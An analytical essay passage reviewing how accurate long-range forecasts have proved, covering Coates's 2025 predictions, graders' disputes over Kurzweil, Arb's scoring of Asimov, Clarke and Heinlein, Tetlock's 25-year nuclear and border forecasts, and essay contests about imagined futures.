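The American consultant Joseph Coates made far more detailed claims about the same year. In November 1994 he gave a lecture on 83 assumptions about 2025, meant as a framework for planning the next 30 years, according to PSW Science's *The 2,033rd Meeting of the Society* (1994). Eighteen large organisations sponsored the project, and his team later added 24 developments they thought slightly less probable.

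Hines, one of the team, graded all 107 forecasts about halfway to their target date. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009), he rated 66% as on track, 22% as needing a boost, 8% as coming soon and 4% as already happening. He called the 66% amazingly close to an earlier result from Edward Cornish of the World Future Society, who had judged 23 of 34 forecasts from 1967 (68%) to be right. The two figures aren't comparable, because Cornish graded forecasts whose dates had passed, whereas "on track" is itself a forecast. More than a dozen other futurists graded the list less favorably, averaging 3.42 on a five-point scale compared with Hines's 4.05.

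Now that 2025 has passed, we can check some of the midway grades. Six of the predictions were about new political arrangements:

- a national health system in the US
- old-age support in the US based on need, after the likely collapse of Social Security
- electronic referendums that influence US national decisions
- a global currency
- new international law to regulate migration and citizenship
- supranational government that deals effectively with problems from war to narcotics

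None of the six predictions came about. In 2009 Hines rated three of them as on track: the change to Social Security, the currency and the migration law. He also thought the world was on track to tow Antarctic icebergs to dry places such as Baja California.

Coates's team did better when they predicted that something would last. They correctly predicted that English would still be the common language of business and science and that terrorism would still be a problem, but a forecaster who assumed no change would have predicted the same. The team's figure for world population, 8.4 billion, was about 2% too high.

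They predicted that expert systems, which are programs built from rules that specialists supply, would develop until machines could "mimic or surpass human learning". In 2009 Hines rated this prediction as needing a boost. By 2025 machines did match or beat people at a great many tasks, but using neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. Whether the prediction counts as right depends on whether it had to name the right technology.

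Washingtonian's *In 1994, the World Future Society Predicted Life in 2025* judges Coates strongest on technology and weakest on politics, above all for expecting a worldwide middle class to bring stability and democracy. The magazine also lists things he missed, such as the global rise of authoritarianism and the loneliness the internet has caused. Hardly any grading exercises count such omissions. Graders also make mistakes. The magazine marks his prediction of longer lives wrong because life expectancy in advanced nations "has gone down", but American life expectancy has risen from about 76 in 1994 to about 79 now.

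### Four grades for Ray Kurzweil

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has published technology predictions with specific dates since 1990, and graders disagree widely about his record. Peter Diamandis, who founded a company with him, claimed that 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two, for a total of 86%.

Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* summarises how two groups of volunteers graded the predictions that Kurzweil published in 1999. The volunteers rated about as many of his predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. They rated 52% of his predictions for 2019 flatly false, and almost three times as many false or weakly false as true or weakly true.

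Kurzweil's lowest grade comes from the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited. He got four of 59 predictions right, or 7%, if every part of a prediction had to come true by its date. For example, he predicted that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. That counts as wrong because of the rings and pins, even though people did use computers the size of books.

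Even the volunteers' grades are much harsher when averaged for each prediction. About 12% of their individual ratings of the 2019 predictions were "true", but the volunteers disagreed so much that only three of the 105 predictions had an average rating that rounds to "true".

The 86% is hard to defend, since even lenient volunteers arrived at a far lower figure. The 7% may be too harsh on a man who made some bold claims and was sometimes roughly right about what would happen but expected it too soon. Still, the four successful predictions don't show much foresight. One was that there would be no global economic collapse. Another was that deaf people would widely use cochlear implants, which only required a slow existing trend to continue.

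Under the same strict rule, the first part of *Visions* (1997), by the physicist Michio Kaku, scores 3%, and *Futurewise* (1998), by the business speaker Patrick Dixon, scores 10%. One person assigned all the strict grades, so another strict grader's scores might well differ by a few points.

A predictor can also get a high score by choosing easy questions. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against other people's overconfident claims. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won because Britain left a month after the deadline. Caplan's record is a good reason to believe him when he bets against something, but his method can't reveal a big change until it is already likely.

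### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky, who then helped run a large grant-making foundation, wanted to know whether long-range predictions about AI deserve to be taken seriously. He asked the research firm Arb to grade the predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, so their fame didn't depend on having predicted well.

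Arb's researchers searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and scored each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous/near miss. Karnofsky gives these results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the ambiguous | Right, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
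| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky uses the first set of percentages. A stricter grader would count near misses as failures, but the last column shows that doing so changes the results only moderately and can't explain why Asimov did five times as well as Kurzweil.

Dates probably explain more. Most of the three writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Kurzweil's predictions usually had to come true by a particular year. Arb's scorers also accepted looser wording. They marked as right two statements that a strict grader would leave out. One was that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full, which would be true whatever happened. The other was that the effects of waste and pollution would become more apparent.

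The writers' better predictions were still far from obvious. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Excluding ambiguous predictions, Asimov was right on 10 of the 21 that Arb's scorers considered difficult, Clarke on 14 of 24, and Heinlein on 1 of 17.

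Karnofsky concludes that Asimov's record was impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad, and that the overall record is "fine". He admits that there is no benchmark for "fine" and that other people could judge the same predictions differently. One reader of his essay, for example, objected to Arb marking Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. The reader has a point, because Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961.

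*Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes a small test of how much such grades depend on the grader. Spicer had a language model find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The model gave the same score as Arb on seven of the ten predictions both identified. Its scores had tended to be harsher than Arb's until Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring them closer, so the two would probably have disagreed more without that change.

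### Technology forecasts

Other researchers have graded lists of technology forecasts, and their results differ just as much. The best-known list is from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate each innovation from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and counted it as a success if its average rating was 2 or lower.

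*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collects forecasts for the year 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. It also summarises two earlier studies. Fye and colleagues (2013) checked whether technologies had arrived close to the predicted year, and Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) checked 18 forecasts about mental health care.

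| Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 years | Eight judges' average rating was "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| 81 military technologies | 20–30 years | A tested system existed anywhere, or was on sale or in trial use; partial credit allowed | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues' technology events | 11 years or more | Arrived within 30% of the horizon, early or late | 14% |
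| 18 developments in mental health care | 30 years | The forecaster said correctly whether it would happen | 72% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from the scoring rules. Fye's team would count a 25-year forecast as wrong if the technology arrived ten years early, while Kott and Perconti would count it as right. Kott and Perconti also ignored how widely the technology was used, and they deleted caveats such as "if research makes enough progress". Fye's team had excluded forecasts beyond 20 years as outliers, so their 14% is weak evidence about the 20-to-30-year range. Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later applied the same 30% rule to a different set of forecasts and found about a third were right.

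The ten experts who graded the military forecasts were senior scientists employed by the US Army, and Kott and Perconti held senior posts at its research laboratory. People in those positions may well favor long-range military research, though there is no sign in the paper that the experts graded unfairly. Kott and Perconti also published two years before the deadline, so the grades miss any changes in 2019 or 2020. Their figure for forecasts that pointed to promising directions of research is even higher, at 89%, but a forecast can meet that standard without coming true.

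Accuracy also varied by type of technology. Forecasts about sensing, communication, computing and electronic warfare averaged 87%, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 65%. The worst category, weapons fired at targets in plain view, averaged 50%, partly because the sources contradicted each other. One source predicted no laser weapons or electromagnetic guns on aircraft, while others predicted both, so about half of those forecasts had to be wrong.

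Albright's judges found a similar pattern in Kahn and Wiener's list. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication succeeded, compared with half or fewer in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included business computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst included human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining. Albright argues that computers were already clearly getting cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so the forecasters only had to expect those trends to continue.

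Hines graded the same 100 forecasts and found that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% were close. Counting the close ones as correct would raise Kahn and Wiener's score from about half to about three-quarters.

Even the higher figure would have disappointed Kahn and Wiener, who wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen. The book supports this reading, because it also lists 25 "less likely" innovations with chances between about 17% and 83%, which suggests that they put the main 100 above 83%. If so, they were very overconfident. Karnofsky replies that overconfident forecasters may still have useful things to say. That seems right as long as readers ignore the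 stated confidence, since a 45% chance of a major new technology is worth a planner's attention.

### Are social predictions harder than technical ones?

Arb's scorers separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would affect the economy or culture, so the two kinds can be roughly compared. Across all three writers, excluding ambiguous cases, 110 of 216 purely technical predictions were right (51%), compared with 61 of 173 of the others (35%). All three men did worse on the others, with Asimov scoring 73% on technical predictions and 32% on the rest.

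This agrees with the impression in *Futurism's Track Record* that futurists have been fairly good at judging what would become technically possible, but often too optimistic about dates and poor at foreseeing long-term social consequences. For example, Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would become much cheaper. He concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005, but people bought mobile phones instead.

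The comparison is imperfect because Arb discarded predictions unrelated to technology, which excluded most of politics. Some social predictions are also not hard. Hines's colleagues gave Coates's team its best marks for population, which is a social subject. The mental health forecasts were partly social, and 13 of 18 were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well only about 5% of the time. The difficulty of a prediction may depend more on how fast its subject changes and whether the trend is already visible than on whether the subject is technical or social. Coates's team was right about the slow growth of population and the staying power of English, but wrong about new institutions that governments had to agree to create.

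### Habits of good and bad predictors

Many of the predictors with poor records applied one big idea to everything. Kurzweil's was that technological progress keeps accelerating. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually, so people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking as they aged. At the time, it was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the US and 0.3 worldwide. Kaku similarly assumed that computer chips would keep getting cheaper at their past rate until 2020, when a microprocessor would cost a tenth of a cent.

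These forecasts also extrapolated from a visible trend, the method Albright credits for Kahn and Wiener's success with computers. The difference seems to be how far the trend had to continue for the forecasts to come true. Kahn and Wiener's required only that computers become cheap and common, whereas Kaku's required the price to fall a hundredfold in twenty years.

Pessimists made the same kind of mistake. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. When this didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Kurzweil likewise moved his date for unlimited life expectancy from 2011 to 2029. Neither seems to have asked what the first error implied about his method. Hines admits that futurists have little incentive to revisit old forecasts, because clients decide whether to act on a forecast soon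 after they receive it. He argues that a forecast is good if it makes people think and act, even if it turns out wrong. That may be a fair defence of a scenario, but a client who builds a factory because of a forecast needs the forecast to be right.

Predictors who knew their subject in detail appear to have done better. In 2004 the software engineer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about computing, mostly for the next five to ten years. About half were right, compared with 7% of Kurzweil's under the same strict grading rule. Microsoft executives wrote memos in the 1990s that correctly predicted the web browser would become a platform for other software, as Windows was. But Yegge was predicting a much nearer future than most of the futurists, and the Microsoft memos gave no dates to check. Inside knowledge also didn't guarantee accuracy. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer, who had plenty of it, wrongly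 said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

Successful experts are also easy to find after the fact. People remember Yegge and the Microsoft memos because their predictions turned out well, and nobody has collected the forecasts of all the equally knowledgeable engineers and executives who were wrong. The evidence that deep knowledge helps forecasters is therefore weaker than the evidence that famous futurists forecast badly, because the futurists at least came from a list that somebody else had made.

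Hindsight also affects how difficult an old prediction looks. Arb's scorers tried to judge how far each prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its time, but they already knew which had come true. The idea of a phone that displays documents may seem obvious to someone who owns one, or brilliant to someone who admires Asimov. None of these graders had a poll from the time showing what people then expected.

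## How well experts forecast borders and nuclear weapons 25 years ahead

The people who graded Asimov and Kurzweil had no probabilities to score and usually no rival forecasts from the time, but one study has both. In 1988 and 1997 Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-educated professionals how likely particular countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues published the scores in 2024.

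### The dart-throwing chimp

These questions were a sideline to a much larger project on forecasts of one to five years, which Tetlock described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock 2011) reports that about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same.

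The book became famous for a cruder message, that experts forecast no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock recalls that Michael Gove, a leading Brexit campaigner, cited the book as a reason to doubt the many experts who opposed leaving the EU. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock calls this "a somewhat dangerous misreading of the book".

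The "chimp" is harder to beat than it sounds. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, explains that each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and that the chimp gave each a one-third chance. Someone who puts 100% on a single outcome has to be right two-thirds of the time to match the chimp's Brier score, so an expert could know a good deal about a country and still lose through overconfidence. Tetlock's experts were overconfident, as events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

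Caplan (2007), in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, adds that Tetlock left out easy questions, which experts would have got right and a random guesser would not. Tetlock also tested Berkeley undergraduates, who did far worse than both the experts and a random guesser. This is the only comparison in Tetlock's book that is relevant to Gove's argument, which depends on ordinary people forecasting at least as well as experts.

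Good forecasters differed from bad ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock borrowed the name "hedgehogs" for people who apply one big idea to everything and "foxes" for people who combine many ideas and doubt all of them a little. The foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't. When events surprised them, they changed their minds 59% as much as they should have according to probability theory, compared with 19% for the hedgehogs. Years of experience made little difference, and specialists did hardly any better in their own fields than in other people's. But the main study had no results beyond five years, so it couldn't show whether forecasts for 25 years ahead were futile.

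### The 25-year questions

Thirteen people answered the long-range questions in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues classed four of the 1988 group and eleven of the 1997 group as nuclear specialists, because these people said that much of their career had involved the subject or, in 1997, that they had written about it. Nine of the 1997 group were specialists on borders and secession by a similar test. The others were highly educated professionals who worked on something else, so "generalists" describes them better than "non-experts".

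The researchers looked for subjects that change slowly but do sometimes change, and they left out cases that were too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear weapon. For each of the two years, they listed 21 candidates for nuclear weapons, including countries with active programmes, countries that had given theirs up, and terrorist groups. A candidate counted as a nuclear power once it had officially declared its weapons and tested at least one. India and Pakistan did so in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and India was only on the 1988 list, so five of the 42 cases (12%) changed.

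The border questions covered 40 possible secessions and boundary changes, from Quebec to the Russia-Ukraine border. Nine of them (23%) happened.

Forecasters chose probabilities from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Most finished the nuclear questions in about an hour, or roughly three minutes per country and one minute per forecast.

### Specialists won on weapons but not on borders

These are the Brier scores at each distance, where lower is better.

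| Forecaster | Nuclear: 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | Borders: 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Base rate for every case | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| "Nothing changes" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used the true frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. Both groups still forecast more accurately than the rule at 10 and 25 years on both subjects.

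Across all three distances, the nuclear specialists averaged 0.034 and the generalists 0.057. The specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time (15 of 66 forecasts), compared with 45% for the generalists (37 of 83). Tetlock and colleagues had expected the specialists to raise more false alarms, because people who study a danger for a living have some incentive to exaggerate it.

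Nearly all of the specialists' lead came from better discrimination, and the two groups were about equally well calibrated. The average 25-year forecasts for individual countries show where the lead came from. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published these averages in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentaries.

| Country | Specialists | Generalists | Declared nuclear power within 25 years? |
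|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

The generalists knew which five countries to worry about but gave all five about the same chance of getting nuclear weapons. The specialists distinguished among the five, and they were more willing to dismiss rich countries such as Japan and Taiwan that could build a bomb but had not.

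The reply also reports a measure of discrimination: the chance that a randomly chosen forecast for a case that changed gave a higher probability of change than one for a case that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' score barely fell, from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' score fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75 over the same horizons.

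Border specialists were no more accurate than generalists. Their Brier score across all time horizons was 0.097, slightly worse than the generalists' 0.092, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. In forecasts 25 years ahead, the specialists gave an average probability of 37% to the border changes that happened, and the generalists gave 41%. As forecasts reached further ahead, error grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

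### Why specialist knowledge helped with only one of them

In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast suggests that well-informed newspaper readers predict too many future nuclear powers because they underestimate the technical difficulty of building a bomb. Border disputes take less technical knowledge to follow, and they are common enough that generalists have seen many of them.

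The political scientist Daniel Treisman offers a more general rule, which Tetlock and colleagues endorse in their reply. Knowledge helps most when the causes of an event are fairly regular but not obvious. Everybody forecasts well when the causes are obvious, and nobody does when they are irregular. The steps to a nuclear weapon are few and well understood, whereas borders change for reasons that differ from one country to the next. Probably no one is an expert on secession in all of Sri Lanka, Nigeria, Canada and Spain, either.

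Treisman's own research includes a case in which the distant future is easier to predict than the near future. He found that higher incomes go with a move to democracy over 10 to 20 years, but not reliably over shorter periods. Development makes democracy more likely, but the change usually happens only after a trigger such as an economic crisis or the fall of a leader. A forecaster may be right that a trigger will come within 20 years without being able to say when.

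Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*, blames the generalists' errors on a popular theory of world politics, which holds that no state can fully trust its protectors, so any state with dangerous neighbours and enough money will eventually want a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted perhaps 25 nuclear powers, and sixty years later there were nine. Tetlock and colleagues checked the forecasts for eight states that are considered at risk under the theory but stayed non-nuclear. The generalists had given all of them except Germany and Iran a higher chance of getting the bomb than the specialists had. That fits Solingen's account, though most of the gaps are only a few percentage points.

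All these explanations came after the results were known. With only two subjects to compare, almost any difference between nuclear weapons and borders could explain them.

### What averaging added

Tetlock and colleagues also averaged the forecasts of groups of different sizes. When a group was large enough, its average was more accurate than both its typical member and the base-rate rule. This held for borders and nuclear weapons, no matter how many years ahead the forecasts looked. Most of the improvement came from the first few people in the group.

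Arithmetic guarantees part of the gain from averaging forecasts. Suppose two people give an event 20% and 60%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, but their average forecast of 40% scores 0.36. The gain of 0.04 equals the variance of the two forecasts. Averaging therefore helps most where people disagree most, and in this study it helped most at 25 years. The 2005 data fit the same pattern. Hedgehogs made extreme errors in different directions, and their average forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the average fox forecast beat only about 70% of individual foxes.

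Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If the whole panel thinks a border is safe, the average will say so too.

The researchers also tried a more elaborate method, which uses the distance between each forecast and the base rate to estimate how much each person knows that the others do not. It did best at 5 and 10 years, but the simple average was slightly better at 25 years. They suggest that people have different useful information about the next decade, but that their disagreements about the next 25 years are mostly noise. This method also used the true base rates, which a government asking a panel about 2050 won't have. That is another reason to use the simple average.

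### How far forecasters let risk build up

Someone who gives an event a 10% chance of happening within five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give it 19% within ten years and 41% within 25. The forecasters raised their probabilities by an average of four percentage points between the 5-year and 10-year horizons, and by another eight between the 10-year and 25-year horizons. But most who started at 10% or more raised them too little to fit a constant risk.

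The forecasters may have stuck too closely to their first number, or they may have had good reasons, since a country that has gone ten years without testing a bomb may have lost interest in having one. Tetlock and colleagues favour the first explanation for this period. They also argue that the nuclear specialists were more logical as well as more accurate, because their answers came closest to the constant-risk figures. The evidence that they were more logical is weaker than the evidence that they were more accurate, because specialists did not differ reliably from anyone else when the researchers tested the claim with a regression.

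In another exercise from the 2005 project, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. When he split the question into detailed branches about elections, referendums and recessions, the probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes, who could imagine a way for almost anything to happen.

### Scoring other versions of history

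Forecasters can score well by luck. To see how much luck mattered, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the same forecasts as if some events had turned out differently. They measured the nuclear specialists' lead by dividing the average gap in Brier scores by how much that gap varied from question to question. With the actual outcomes, the lead was 0.40, which statisticians would call a small to medium effect.

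The most plausible change was to suppose that Iran became a nuclear power between 2008 and 2022. The specialists' lead over the generalists grew slightly, to 0.43, because they had given Iran a higher chance. The researchers then imagined an arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also got nuclear weapons. Both groups' errors rose steeply, but the lead fell only to 0.36. On borders, supposing that Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had broken away made both groups a little less accurate and still left no clear difference between them.

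In their reply, the researchers concede that the specialists' lead would "vanish fast" if a nuclear Iran had led other countries, in the Arab world and beyond, to get the bomb. The specialists had been confident that countries like Egypt and Saudi Arabia would not get it, so each extra nuclear power there would have hurt their accuracy more than the generalists'.

### The nuclear war that did not happen

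In 1997 the researchers also asked for the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25. The generalists gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. The next table shows the scores for the 10- and 25-year forecasts together, and what those scores would have been if somebody had used one.

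| What happens | Brier: specialists | Brier: generalists | Logarithmic: specialists | Logarithmic: generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war by 2022 (the real outcome) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Nuclear war between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| Nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |

Either war would have put the generalists ahead. Under the Brier score, the specialists would have lost a bit more than twice their peacetime lead if a war had come early. Under the logarithmic score, which gives a much larger penalty for assigning a low probability to something that happens, they would have lost nearly five times their lead. Tetlock and colleagues point out that this follows from logic alone, because whenever the best forecasters think a catastrophe less likely than other people do, they will look best until it happens and worst afterwards.

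The specialists' better score on this question is therefore very weak evidence that they were right. The chance of avoiding a nuclear war in those 25 years was 89% if the true risk was 11%, and 82% if it was 18%. Someone who initially thought the two risk figures equally likely should, after 25 years without a nuclear war, be about 52% confident in the lower one.

A good record on other questions should count for something, but it is unclear how much. Forecasts of nuclear war depended heavily on theory. People who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher chances of war, with a correlation of 0.55 at ten years and 0.77 at a century. That opinion did not correlate with their forecasts of which countries would get the bomb. So a person could be excellent at predicting which country would next get nuclear weapons without having any special insight into whether anyone would use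 them. The record doesn't help with the distant future either, because the two groups gave nearly the same chances of war within 50 years (29% and 30%) and within a century (40% and 42%).

Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes, which penalizes forecasters more heavily for dismissing a real danger. That seems sensible, but the penalty comes only after the catastrophe, too late to be of much use. A planner who gets a low estimate for something that has never happened should ask for the reasoning behind it and check whether the plan would still make sense if the risk were two or three times as high.

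### Tiny samples and chosen questions

The researchers acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. The study had few specialists, and as few as three answered some of the 1988 questions. The definition of expertise was crude, and everyone was in a hurry.

The probability scale was also too coarse for rare events. It had no options between 0 and 10%, and forecasters were told to round down if the chance seemed closer to zero. They gave zero in 65% of their answers. Rounding to zero barely affects Brier scores but can distort logarithmic ones. To avoid infinite penalties, the researchers counted each zero as 1%. A forecaster who thought the chance was 4% and wrote zero, as instructed, would be scored as if they had thought it was 1%.

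The statistical tests probably make the nuclear result look firmer than it is. They treat 126 combinations of country, starting year and forecast length as independent, but a country that gets nuclear weapons within ten years also has them within 25. The specialists' successes involve only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and the first two tested weapons within weeks of each other. The specialists may have foreseen only two things, an arms race in South Asia and a North Korean bomb. The nine border changes also overlap, since three involved Ethiopia, two Russia and two Serbia.

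The researchers concede that they chose questions forecasters had a reasonable chance of getting right, and that the period was fairly calm. A related objection is that specialists did well only on easy cases such as Sweden and Brazil. The researchers reply that the specialists' lead holds even among just the three countries that got the bomb. This check is weaker than it sounds, because anyone who raised every probability would also score better on those three. The lead also holds when the researchers add Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, which is more convincing.

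They also extended their accuracy curves beyond the data. On the fitted curves, border forecasts become no better than answering 50% to every question after about 50 years, while the nuclear specialists would still beat that rule after a century. These projections are weak because the curves are fitted to only three points. The 50% rule is also easy to beat when events are rare. At 25 years, predicting no change already does slightly better than the experts on borders and far better on nuclear weapons.

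Poast's deeper objection is that a good theory seldom gives a plain yes or no. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to war and instability, but a footnote made this depend on the end of NATO. NATO expanded instead. Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate, but it seems fairer to call it untested, because its condition was not met. Still, Poast is right that a government wants to know what would raise or lower a risk. Two estimates of the chance of an Iranian bomb, one with tighter sanctions and one with looser ones, are more useful to it than a single figure of 30%.

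### What sceptics and moderates can each claim

Moderates can now cite a documented case of forecasting skill at 25 years, based on probabilities recorded in advance. On nuclear weapons, specialists beat both well-educated forecasters from outside the field and a rule that used the true base rate. Sceptics who thought this impossible should revise their view somewhat. Even on borders, where specialist knowledge added nothing, informed people did better than the base rate.

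Sceptics can say that specialists had no advantage on one of only two subjects, that the other result depends on a handful of countries, and that a different decade might have reversed it. They can add that nobody knew in 1997 which subject would prove predictable. A planner who wants to use experts for 2050 faces the same difficulty.

Both sides can explain away almost any result, so Tetlock and colleagues want them to commit to numerical predictions before the next study. Sceptics might predict that specialists' lead beyond five years will be zero, give or take 0.1, on the scale where the nuclear specialists scored 0.40. Moderates might predict a lead of 0.20, give or take 0.15. The nuclear result would then greatly surprise the sceptics and mildly surprise the moderates. But the researchers devised both predictions after seeing the data, so the result doesn't count as a failed prediction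 for either side.

In their reply, the researchers propose another tournament, to run from 2024 to 2049. Some generalists would get a short checklist asking whether a state has the technology and money for a bomb, and whether its leaders think the benefits outweigh the sanctions. If the checklist closed most of the gap in accuracy between generalists and specialists, a government could get much of the value of nuclear expertise by asking a few good questions. The researchers expect a checklist to help less with borders, which can change in too many ways to list.

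## What forecasting contests have shown

Organisers of a contest about the distant future can't wait for the outcome before awarding prizes. The tournament that Tetlock and colleagues proposed, for example, would not produce its last scores until 2049. Most organisers therefore reward something they can judge sooner, such as an appealing story or accuracy over a year or two. Winning is evidence of skill at whatever the judges rewarded, which may have little to do with accuracy over decades.

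### Prizes for imagined futures

In 2000 The Economist and the oil company Shell ran an essay contest called "The World in 2050". It drew more than 3,000 entries from 75 countries, and the $20,000 first prize went to Bill Douglass, a student at the University of Houston. The judges included The Economist's editor, Shell's chairman and the co-founder of a scenario-planning consultancy. They could not check the essays against events in 2050, so they could only judge how persuasive they were. The winning essay will be more accurate than the average entry only if what seemed plausible in 2000 also happens by 2050.

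In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on the dangers and benefits of powerful technologies, ran a similar contest, the *Worldbuilding competition*, for hopeful accounts of 2045. It attracted 144 teams from 44 countries and offered up to $100,000 in prizes. The organisers stated that "worldbuilding is not prediction", and entrants had to assume that AGI had existed for at least five years, that the US, the EU and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, and that there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes.

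One of these assumptions, that there would be no major war, was in doubt before the deadline. The contest opened in January 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine in February, and entries were due in April. The rules didn't define a major war, so it's unclear whether the invasion had already made the contest's scenario impossible.

The rules also encouraged detail. Entrants had to supply two events and one statistic for every year from 2022 to 2045, or 72 claims in all, and the Future of Life Institute warned that incomplete timelines would be at a disadvantage. Even if each claim independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all 72 were true would be only about 2.5%. The first few years of these timelines could now be graded, but the Institute planned to announce the prizes in June 2022, too early for those grades to affect them.

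Several people objected to the format when the Institute announced it. One expected superintelligence to follow AGI within a couple of years, and so thought no plausible story could fit the rules. An organiser replied that such a fast change was not guaranteed, citing a Metaculus forecast that put the chance of a gap of more than five years at about 20%. By that figure, the slow transition the contest seemed to assume was unlikely, and also requiring peace and a stable balance of power would lower the probability further.

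Another critic objected more generally that entrants who have to write a happy ending will tend to assume good luck on everything beyond anyone's control, such as how hard it is to make AI safe. The critic compared this to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID-19. They would have described a less infectious virus and more effective masks than the real ones, and a government that planned by those stories would have chosen the wrong policies.

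The contest could still be useful to planners. The Institute hoped to find policy ideas in the entries, and it traced several of its existing campaigns to an earlier worldbuilding event. One finalist described a world in which better methods of governing and making decisions help people manage AI safely. The value of this proposal doesn't depend on whether the world adopts it by 2045.

### Metaculus's forecasts to 2122

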